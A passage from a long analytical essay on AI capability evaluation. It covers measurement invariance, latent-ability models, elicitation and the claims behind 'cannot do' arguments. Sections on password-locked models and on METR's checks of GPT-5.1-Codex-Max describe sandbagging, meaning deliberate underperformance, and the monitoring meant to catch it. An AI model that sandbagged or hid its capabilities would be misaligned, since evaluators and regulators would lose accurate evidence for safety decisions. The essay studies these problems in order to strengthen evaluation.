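An even shift is least plausible when the budget changes, because long tasks run out of tokens first. Changing the budget will therefore usually change the mixture of skills in the score by making it depend more or less on long tasks. For formats, Sclar and colleagues found reversals between two Llama 2 models, which suggest the third pattern, though these models are older. The reversals between scaffolds on τ-bench also suggest this pattern, but they come from only 15 tasks.

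Conditions can also interact. McFadyen and colleagues ran their budget study with a single scaffold, and they caution that the scaffold may explain some differences between benchmarks. HealthBench's flat curve, for example, could reflect a poor match between the scaffold and the task.

### Questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have tested invariance most directly on personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 60-statement questionnaire 100 times, with the temperature at 1 so that the answers varied. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers to it. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%.

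This comparison treats repeated runs of one model as a population, which Sühr and colleagues concede is disputable. Runs of GPT-4 differ because of random sampling, whereas people differ because of their personalities, so it would be surprising if the two sets of differences had the same structure.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), could not formally compare loadings between people and language models. The comparison requires the model of human personality to fit each group's answers reasonably well, and it did not fit the answers of any language model.

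The failure might only show that human personality is the wrong thing to look for in a machine. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers to the direct statements formed five groups that reappeared when he split the data in half, but a formal statistical model with five traits still fitted poorly.

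Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements ("I tend to ...") and with short scenarios that had four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Each tendency had only five scenarios, compared with 20 statements, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Even so, the results give little reason to believe that both formats measured the same trait.

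These results don't transfer directly to tests of capability. A model answering a questionnaire describes itself, and its description may have little to do with what it does, whereas a model taking a mathematics test has to solve the problems.

### The same benchmark in several languages

Translation is a better test case because it tests the same weights on the same problems under different conditions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven. They estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language.

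Difficulty was fairly stable across languages. For the mathematics problems, it scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 means all languages rank the items identically and 0 means no agreement. *Discrimination*, which corresponds to the loading and measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, scored only 0.19. This low figure is probably not just noise, since estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language.

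The researchers needed a common scale to look for differential item functioning. A model may score lower in Swahili because it is worse at mathematics in that language or because the Swahili problems are harder, and matching models on ability requires assuming which explanation is true. The researchers instead aligned each language with English using *anchor items*, the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than this alignment predicted.

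On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions tested shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU questions did. The average shift across both benchmarks would move a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points. A model's scores in two languages therefore often reflect different mixtures of easy and hard questions.

All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. Translation is also a bigger change than a new layout, since a bad translation can alter the question itself. Dhar and colleagues think that retranslating or removing the affected items could fix much of the problem.

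### Tests of capability benchmarks across conditions

No study appears to have formally tested a capability benchmark for measurement invariance across prompts, scaffolds or budgets. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing methods applied to language models, notes that researchers discuss measurement invariance mainly when they use the models to test people.

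The design would be simple. An evaluator would give many AI models the same items under two conditions and fit a statistical model in which each item is equally difficult in both. The evaluator would then let the difficulties differ between conditions, except for some anchor items, and check whether the predictions improve. Letting the shifts in difficulty also vary between AI models would detect the third pattern.

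The closest existing study concerns answer formats. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, extend the Rasch model by placing models and items on a map:

P(success) = σ(θ_m − b_i − d_mi)

Here d_mi is the distance between model m and item i. Two models can have the same overall score but be close to different items, so they succeed on different questions.

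Luo and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions in several ways. Using the same prompt, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the option letters with those it gave to the full text of the options. When they scored the letters, items with the same correct letter clustered more closely on the map, so which questions a model got right depended more on the position of the right answer. Rankings hardly changed, though. For 17 models, the rank correlation between scoring letters and scoring text without displayed letters was 0.98. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so their order would be hard to disturb, and the result is weaker evidence about closely matched models.

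Such patterns can be extreme. In separate data from 1,348 models, one model answered a set of 250 yes/no logic puzzles by getting all 122 "yes" items right and all 128 "no" items wrong, and another did the reverse. Their scores, 49% and 51%, are nearly the same and provide almost no information about their ability to reason logically. A format change that removed the first model's apparent preference for "yes" would make many items easier for it and many others harder, but would not affect a model without that preference.

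One remedy is to estimate such preferences and subtract them. When Luo and colleagues did this to the letter scores, agreement with the ranking from text scoring fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Statistical correction is therefore a poor substitute for testing models in the format the claim is about.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits an agent's estimated ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into a model part and a scaffold part. The model parts correlate at 0.97 with abilities estimated from a single scaffold. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because each model had run in only about three scaffolds on average, including that one. It also doesn't show whether changing the scaffold made individual tasks harder or easier.

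### Why these tests are difficult to run

Invariance tests need many examinees. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that a developer can track one model on a custom benchmark, but psychometric models need a larger sample. Running the same model again doesn't enlarge the sample. Contreras had 30 runs of each of his 25 models and still treated his sample size as 25.

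The available models are also related to one another. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a handful of originals. An evaluator who tests a hundred fine-tuned copies of Llama learns little about how a scaffold affects GPT or Claude. It is also unclear what population any sample of models should represent.

Items can also be related, because benchmark designers often produce many questions by varying one template. A model that misreads the template may fail them all. Standard statistical models treat answers as independent once ability is known, so 100 variants of one question count as 100 separate pieces of evidence. The analysis can then show a statistically significant shift that comes from one awkward sentence in the template.

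Shifts are also hard to detect when scores are high. A shift of 1 on the Rasch scale lowers a 99.3% chance of success only to 98.2%. An item that every model solves in both conditions provides almost no information about its difficulty or loading.

### Whether full invariance is too much to ask

If evaluators insisted on full invariance, they could compare almost nothing, because almost any change of condition will alter at least one item, and a large enough sample will make even a trivial shift statistically significant. Tests of people often fall short of full invariance too. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, for example, did not reach full scalar invariance between the groups it compared.

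Psychometricians usually reply that *partial invariance* is enough. On this view, researchers can compare groups' averages on a trait if some of its items have equal loadings and intercepts across groups, even if those of the other items differ. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* puts the minimum at two invariant intercepts per trait. PISA has relied on partial invariance since 2015.

The difficulty is choosing which items to trust. Two stable items may be enough to calculate a difference, but they are weak evidence that the whole test measures the same thing in both groups. Robitzsch and colleagues also cite simulations in which leaving out the shifted items gave less precise trend estimates than keeping every item. In those simulations, the shifts were scattered around zero and largely cancelled out. The effects of a tight token budget would not cancel out, because a lower cap rarely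 makes any task easier.

When the budget changes, an evaluator could use the short tasks that every model finishes under both caps as anchors, then estimate from the remaining tasks how much difficulty the lower cap adds. This works only if short and long tasks depend on the same ability. If long tasks also require planning or keeping track of earlier results, the evaluator cannot tell from the short ones whether the lower cap made the long tasks harder or stopped the test from measuring those skills.

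## Whether there is a stable ability behind the scores

Correcting a score for a harder format or a tighter budget makes sense only if the change leaves something about the model as it was. In most statistical models of tests, that something is θ, the latent ability. To read a score as an estimate of θ, an evaluator needs an argument like this:

1. A model's successes on different tasks come from a common attribute.
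2. The attribute belongs to the model and stays the same when the configuration changes.
3. Elicitation reveals the attribute without adding to it.

If all three premises hold, a score taken after good elicitation estimates the attribute.

### A general factor across benchmarks

The case for a common attribute starts from the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Nearly all the correlations between tests are therefore positive. *Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved variables that could account for such correlations. In people, one general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variance in scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023).

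The same paper found a general factor in language models that accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single weighted combination of the five scores captured 90% of the variance.

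These figures probably overstate how general the factor is. Benchmarks for language models resemble one another more than the tests in a human battery do, and both of the larger studies acknowledge that this may explain part of their result. The choice of models can also inflate the correlations. If a school tests pupils aged 5 to 15 together, arithmetic, vocabulary and running speed will all correlate, because older children do better at all three. Release date has a similar effect in Krakauer's data, explaining between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When he removed this trend, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. But the models share much of their training data, and developers optimise for well-known benchmarks, so some of the remaining correlation may come from how people build models.

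The factor may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024. The newer group had only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

He also subtracted the general factor to look for specialised abilities beneath it. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce an average close to this. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what is left of them nearly sums to zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. Two pairs stayed positively correlated, which is more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

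Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. On 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and transforms the scores, instead produced two factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

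However, nearly the same two factors appeared when Kearns transformed the scores and left out model size. The number of large factors therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores. A factor that correlates with size could also be a real ability that larger models have more of.

A deeper objection is that a general factor can arise without a general ability. Krakauer mentions Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small processes. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each benchmark draws on a random 60 of them. Two benchmarks will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such benchmarks, the best single combination of scores captures about (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64%, of the variance. This is close to the figures for language models, even though hardly any skill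 affects all ten benchmarks.

Krakauer separates *psychometric* g, a statistical regularity, from *psychological* g, a single capacity that causes it. The factor analyses establish the regularity, but they can't show whether one capacity or many overlapping skills produced it.

Some evidence from training suggests that many separate skills lie behind the scores. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, either solved a task reliably or failed it entirely. Larger models were more likely to succeed. The paper's own experiments, on models with up to 410 million parameters, link sudden gains on a task to the moment when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to. Average success could then rise smoothly with size even if each model either had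 the skill or lacked it. Two models with the same θ could also have acquired different skills by chance. The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may be weaker in frontier models.

### Whether the ability persists across configurations

If the attribute belongs to the model, changing the configuration should only make the tasks easier or harder. In the Rasch model, that means adding a shift δ_c for configuration c:

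P(success) = σ(θ_m − b_i − δ_c)

The premise fails if some models need a different shift from others.

Several results fit the simple formula. Three models kept the same order across three scaffolds in *Beyond Final Scores*, and in Corral the choice between two similar scaffolds explained very little. Other results don't fit. Newer models usually gain more from a large inference budget than older ones, so a single shift for the budget can't describe both. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort mattered a great deal with one scaffold and hardly at all with the other, so the effects of two settings aren't simply additive even for one model.

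The premise is therefore a reasonable approximation for similar configurations, but a poor one when a scaffold discards information the model can't recover or a budget cuts off long tasks.

An evaluator could define θ, the ability behind the scores, as the model's best performance in any reasonable configuration. A stable ability would then exist by definition, but any new scaffold might raise the estimate.

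### Abilities that prompting misses

Elicitation can reveal an ability only if the model already has it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish *exhibiting* a capability from *possessing* it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't reasonable in a test of translating French words, because the dictionary supplies the capability.

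Few natural cases of hidden capabilities are known, so the researchers made their own. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried different methods of recovering the hidden performance without the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance each method recovered.

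In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, performance often stayed far below its level with the password, no matter how many the researchers used.

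Reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations and only a mark for each answer, recovered most of the programming performance. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model being imitated was so poor that there were few correct answers to reward.

A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, though still not much. Real hidden abilities could be harder to find, since the strong model had received extra training on the same tasks that the researchers later tried to unlock.

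*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more ways of recovering abilities hidden behind a password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the most effective, putting worked examples in the prompt did fairly well, and directly steering the model's internal activity was ineffective.

Abilities can also be hidden unintentionally. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined the internal workings of models in controlled settings and found that fine-tuning changed their existing capabilities very little. When a model seemed to have lost a capability, a small amount of further training on its original data brought it back.

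Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that image generators had an ability during training before ordinary prompts could bring it out. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and asked for small blue ones, which the training data didn't include. By changing a model's internal representations, they could get small blue circles well before the usual prompt produced them. They only hypothesize that generative models in general acquire abilities this way, because their evidence comes mainly from simple shapes.

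A model may also underperform on purpose, which violates the usual assumption that examinees try to do well. A low score is then weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

These studies are good evidence that prompting can miss an ability, but weaker evidence that elicitation adds nothing. Greenblatt and colleagues built the hidden ability into their models, so their experiments show that fine-tuning can find an existing ability, but not that whatever appears after fine-tuning existed before. If an evaluator fine-tunes an ordinary model on 500 worked solutions and its score rises from 20% to 60%, the evaluator has no password that would reveal how well the model could do before the fine-tuning.

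### Telling uncovering from teaching

One clue to whether a model already had an ability is how much fine-tuning could have added. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new body of knowledge, although it could hold a short rule.

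Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model takes in from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the right answer:

surprise = −log₂ P(right answer)

An answer with a probability of 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 93% has a surprise of about 0.1. The *excess description length*, or EDL, is the total surprise over the n training examples minus what n new examples would cost the finished model:

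EDL = Σ surprise(w_{i−1}, example i) − n × L(w*)

Here w_{i−1} stands for the weights just before example i, w* for the final weights, and L for the average surprise on new examples.

Suppose two models train on 100 questions. Both start at 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.1, so their scores before and after training are the same. The first drops to 0.1 after one question, while the second improves steadily throughout.

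| | Surprise during training | Cost of 100 new answers | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves after one example | 11.9 bits | 10 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Improves steadily | 105 bits | 10 bits | 95 bits |

The first model probably already had the ability and only needed to find out what kind of answer the evaluator wanted. If someone asks "What is 2 + 2?", "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both accurate replies, and one example shows which kind to give. The second model seems to have learned something new.

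Donoway and colleagues also expect each additional example to add less information than the last when training uncovers an ability the model already has. If training teaches a new ability instead, the information per example may rise for a while, because the model needs examples of several parts of the skill before it can use them together.

When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell almost to zero, so the measure doesn't simply reflect the amount of training. When they taught a model the relevant skill first, it later needed only about a tenth to a hundredth as much information to learn the task. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast across several model families and kinds of task, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance.

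Transfer to other subjects gives a different kind of evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on questions from one group of subjects and usually recovered performance in the others, though less evenly on multiple-choice questions. Worked answers in biology contain few facts about history, so a model whose history score improves after training on them probably knew the history already. Transfer is less conclusive for a general method, such as checking each step of a calculation, because a model could learn the method in one subject and use it in another.

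All these signs are matters of degree. Suppose each question in a test depends on one of 20 concepts, chosen at random. A model that knows none of them will need about 72 examples on average to cover them all. A model that lacks only one will already predict 95% of the answers, so it will take in very little information, and its training will look like uncovering an existing ability even though it has learned a new concept. It is similarly hard to tell whether reinforcement learning has uncovered an ability or taught one when it raises the chance of success from 2% to 50%.

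Learning the answer format can also distort the result, because the model learns a lot at the start that is unrelated to the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring surprise only on the answer itself. They also stress that EDL depends on the training method, so a comparison between two models should use the same method for both. They have developed EDL only for fine-tuning on examples, and it measures improvement in prediction, which isn't necessarily understanding.

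Elicitation therefore often reveals existing ability more than it adds new ability, especially when a few examples are enough and the gains carry over to other subjects. An evaluator who fine-tunes on many examples of the tested skill can't assume this.

### Three readings of θ

The evidence supports treating θ as a rough summary of results from similar configurations, but it doesn't show that a single attribute causes those results. People who report the same θ can mean different things by it.

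On one interpretation, the ability θ is a real attribute of the model. Federiakin calls the underlying view the causal theory of measurement: an ability causes the answers to a test, just as the length of a table causes the reading on a ruler. This interpretation leads to the boldest predictions. If one ability affects performance on many tasks, scores should predict performance on new tasks of the same kind, and training that strengthens the ability should improve performance on all of them. Two findings would count against this interpretation: that training greatly improved performance on some of those tasks and left the rest unchanged, or that the tasks whose scores rise and fall together changed with each new group of models.

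Krakauer checked whether the same tasks correlated in different periods and got a mixed result. After he subtracted the general factor, competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but at only 0.13 among those from the following six months. The negative correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science hardly changed (−0.74 and −0.77). He thinks that the broad division between reasoning and routine execution is real, but that the finer groupings depend on which models are in the sample. With so few models in each group, chance could account for much of the change.

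On another reading, a model's ability is a profile of dispositions, one for each configuration, rather than a single number. A full description of it gives the score s(w, c) for every configuration c in a stated set. This reading follows naturally from Harding and Sharadin's account of capability. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are then two entries in its profile, and neither is a distorted estimate of the other. The results on scaffolds and budgets fit this reading easily.

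The weakness of describing a model by a profile of scores, one for each configuration, is that almost any result fits, because the evaluator can always add another entry. A profile is little help in predicting results in configurations that nobody has tried, and it doesn't explain why models that do well in one configuration usually do well in others. The strongest evidence against the profile view would be finding that one number for each model and one shift for each configuration predict results in new configurations as accurately as a detailed profile does. The detail would then be unnecessary, and a common attribute would be a better explanation.

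The most modest reading is that θ is a summary that helps with prediction, whatever produces the scores. Krakauer quotes a similar view of human intelligence, in which g is an index that summarises a system without causing it. Mislevy similarly describes θ as an outsider's summary of behaviour.

To be worth using, such a summary has to predict results it wasn't built from. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how it related to those capabilities, and predicted the highest 20%. Estimates that took account of model size predicted better than the combinations of scores that captured the most variance in the known scores.

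The case for θ as a predictive summary would be weaker if θ failed to predict scores on new tasks or new models, or if a simpler predictor did just as well. Release date is a strong candidate for such a predictor, since it explains about half or more of the variance in most of Krakauer's benchmarks. This reading of θ also includes no claim about causes, so it gives no reason to expect θ to keep predicting well after developers change how they train their models.

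## Which claims each choice of examinee supports

A company buying a coding assistant needs a score for something close to the product its staff will use. It doesn't need to know whether a single latent ability explains the assistant's scores. A government worried about theft of the weights of the model behind that assistant needs a score for a very different examinee. The table lists the examinee needed for each of six common decisions.

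| Decision | Examinee | Treatment of the components | Common mismatch and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or deploying a product | The product as sold | Fix scaffold, tools, budget and safeguards; average over users and runs | Score from a specially tuned set-up: too high |
| Ranking models | Each set of weights in a stated range of configurations | Average over scaffolds, or maximise with equal effort for each model | One scaffold for all: favours the models it suits |
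| Tracking progress | Weights under a constant protocol, or the best system at each date | Fix everything but the weights, or maximise over what was available at the time | Bigger budget and newer scaffold for the newer model only: weights get too much credit |
| Judging danger before release | The model as its most capable likely misuser could run it | Fix that person's access; maximise over prompts, scaffolds and attempts | Safeguarded product with little elicitation: too low |
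| Publishing weights | Every model that outsiders could make from the weights | Maximise over fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and budget | Original weights with today's tools: too low |
| Comparing AI with people | A stated system and a stated group of people | Fix time, tools and attempts for both; average over people and runs | Best of many AI runs against one try per person: favours the AI |

A buyer also has to ask whether the customers in the test resemble its own. In customer-service benchmarks, another language model often plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in four countries, using τ-bench's retail tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower with simulated customers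 than with real people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately hard ones. They also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. A buyer should therefore average an agent's results over people who resemble its own customers.

Caban also reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. A buyer can easily detect this kind of flaw by running a do-nothing agent before looking at anyone's score.

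Tracking progress takes more scores than people usually collect. Suppose a 2024 model scores 30% in a 2024 scaffold and 40% in a 2026 scaffold, while a 2026 model scores 45% and 60% in the same two scaffolds. The best available system has improved by 30 points. The new model alone would have added 15 points and the new scaffold alone 10. The other 5 arise because the new model gains more from the new scaffold than the old model does. An evaluator with only the 30% and 60% scores can't separate these contributions. Developers stop serving old models, so the evaluator should run the old model in the new scaffold while it is still available.

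Before releasing a model inside its own product, a developer has two claims to test, one about what the model can do without safeguards and one about how well the safeguards hold. If the model is harmless without safeguards, their strength hardly matters. A single test of the safeguarded product can't separate the two claims.

### Comparing AI with people

People's scores also depend on something like a configuration: the time, instructions, practice, tools and pay they get. Lampinen's experiment on nested sentences showed that an apparent gap between people and models can come from unequal preparation.

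If a claim compares people and models on a skill such as unaided reasoning, both should get the same instructions, examples and tools. If the claim is about which does a job better, each should have its usual equipment, so a lawyer may use a legal database and a model may use web search.

The claim a score supports also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose 20 doctors average 70% on a set of diagnoses, and a model averages 76% over eight runs but scores 90% if any correct run counts. The 76% supports a claim that the model beats the average doctor on these questions. A fair comparison with the 90% would give each doctor eight tries at each question and count any correct one. The best of the 20 doctors may also score well above 76%, so a claim that the model is "better than doctors" needs to specify which doctors.

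*Frontier Lag* argues that when readers expect a professional standard, they need a human baseline to fully interpret a score. But a baseline isn't enough to show that a system could replace people. METR has found that AI agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real work. Its early-2025 study found that AI made experienced open-source developers little or no more productive, although models could by then complete hour-long benchmark tasks about half the time. Those models are now old, but the gap between benchmarks and real work is a reason to test systems on the job itself.

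### The claim that a model cannot do something

A developer often wants to say that its model can't do something dangerous. One verified success refutes such a claim, while failures support it only indirectly. The argument from failed attempts needs five premises:

1. The evaluators elicited the model at least as well as any likely misuser would.
2. The inference budget was large enough.
3. The model made a real attempt.
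4. The tasks represent the dangerous activity.
5. Nobody will find much stronger methods while people rely on the claim.

Even if all five hold, the failures may be bad luck. After n independent failures, the highest success rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is 45% after 5 attempts and 3% after 100. At a 3% rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the evaluator made ten times as many attempts as the attacker and saw no success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could still be as high as 26%.

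In November 2025, METR made an argument of this kind about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that neither this model nor the models OpenAI was likely to produce in the next six months would speed up AI research more than tenfold, or be able to acquire and defend the resources to operate independently of people. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

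The model also failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that would take a skilled person over 20 hours. Three of the five attempts at each project used an earlier version of the model, so the final version made only two. Failing both is compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. The time horizon is much better evidence because it is based on 170 tasks.

**Elicitation.** The usual objection to the first premise is that someone else might elicit better performance from the model. Answering this requires comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with the misusers'. A hundred full-time specialists can plausibly stand in for a few criminals working alone, but no team can stand in for everyone who might work on a model whose weights are published. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which seemed to do much worse than METR's, though not on exactly the same tasks. OpenAI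 also assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true and did not verify them.

**Budget.** A limited budget may keep a score below what the system could reach, so evaluators need to show that more computation would add little. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is good evidence that more tokens would add little with METR's scaffold, but a scaffold that used tokens differently might have kept improving.

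A model's score may not reflect a real attempt, because the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Fine-tuning can remove this behaviour only if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the training works. If a model underperforms on a single important task that appears only in the test set, fine-tuning won't correct it. Training on human demonstrations may also teach a model to do worse than it could if it is better than the demonstrators.

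METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of it. Only 31 came from the kind of task used to estimate the time horizon. An automatic monitor checked 51 transcripts and flagged seven, all false alarms. In earlier tests, it had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR calls its evidence weak and gives more weight to the score's fit with both the trend and OpenAI's expectations. But a model that underperformed slightly could also stay close to the trend.

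**Representative tasks.** Broken tasks make a model look too weak. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Tasks can also miss the dangerous activity. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks that found none covering evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do these things. METR argues that its own tasks give a rough upper bound because agents usually do worse in the real world. That argument is reasonable for work that people have watched agents do, but weaker for activities that nobody has observed.

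**Stronger methods.** METR addressed the fifth premise by adding a safety margin. It projected the growth of OpenAI's time horizons forward, assumed that similar models might have existed inside the company 60 days before release, and took a pessimistic value from the range of projections. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR used 20 hours as its upper bound and argued that even a time horizon that long would fall short of the danger level.

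The bound was about seven times the measured horizon, so it could still hold if several errors occurred at once. Counting cheating runs as successes and removing the faulty tasks gave a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of 17.4 hours. METR acknowledges that the margin would not cover an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation. The margin is also useful only if evaluators can place later models on the same scale, which METR could not do reliably for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later.

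The other way to respond to better methods is to test repeatedly. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists changes that should prompt a new test: a link to web search, a longer context window, a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, or a third party's new agent framework or way around safeguards. While a developer controls access, it can respond to a bad result by withdrawing a feature or strengthening a safeguard. Once outsiders have the weights, the developer can't remove a danger that a new test reveals.

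The METR report also shows why the evaluator's independence matters. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What the EU and developers require

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others, sets out one way to meet them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may instead show compliance by other means.

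The Code's safety chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risk, commits signatories to use elicitation in full risk assessments that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Suggested methods include changing the inference budget, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning the model and improving prompts. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their risk scenarios. They must also match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools of products they plan or are considering.

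These two requirements call for different examinees, one being the model in a misuser's hands and the other something close to the product. The chapter applies to models, not complete AI systems, but it says risk assessment should consider the surrounding software and the computation available at inference time. It doesn't say how capable a misuser to assume, so two developers could follow the same rule and put in very different amounts of effort.

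Under the Code, evaluators should also have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computation for long runs and reruns, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. METR first received an early version, then another that OpenAI later identified as final. A day after that, OpenAI said a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR shared a preliminary report two days later. A schedule like this leaves little time for elicitation on the exact model the company will release.

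Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points such as a certain amount of training computation or a change in user access. These tests don't have to meet the Code's elicitation standard. They can show that a model needs closer study, but a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight developers reported about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max. Its entries include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pass@5 score better supports a claim about a skilled misuser, who can recognise a good answer, than a claim about an ordinary customer.

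Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What academic papers leave out

Most academic papers have no such rules. *Frontier Lag* searched for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 that evaluated named models on applied tasks. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model extracted details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. Two people coded a sample to check the model's output.

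Many papers did not define their examinee well enough for anyone to test it again:

- 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation.
- 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on.
- 5.6% of those on models that could use tools reported on tool use.
- 1.2% (36 of 3,052) reported every configuration detail that applied.

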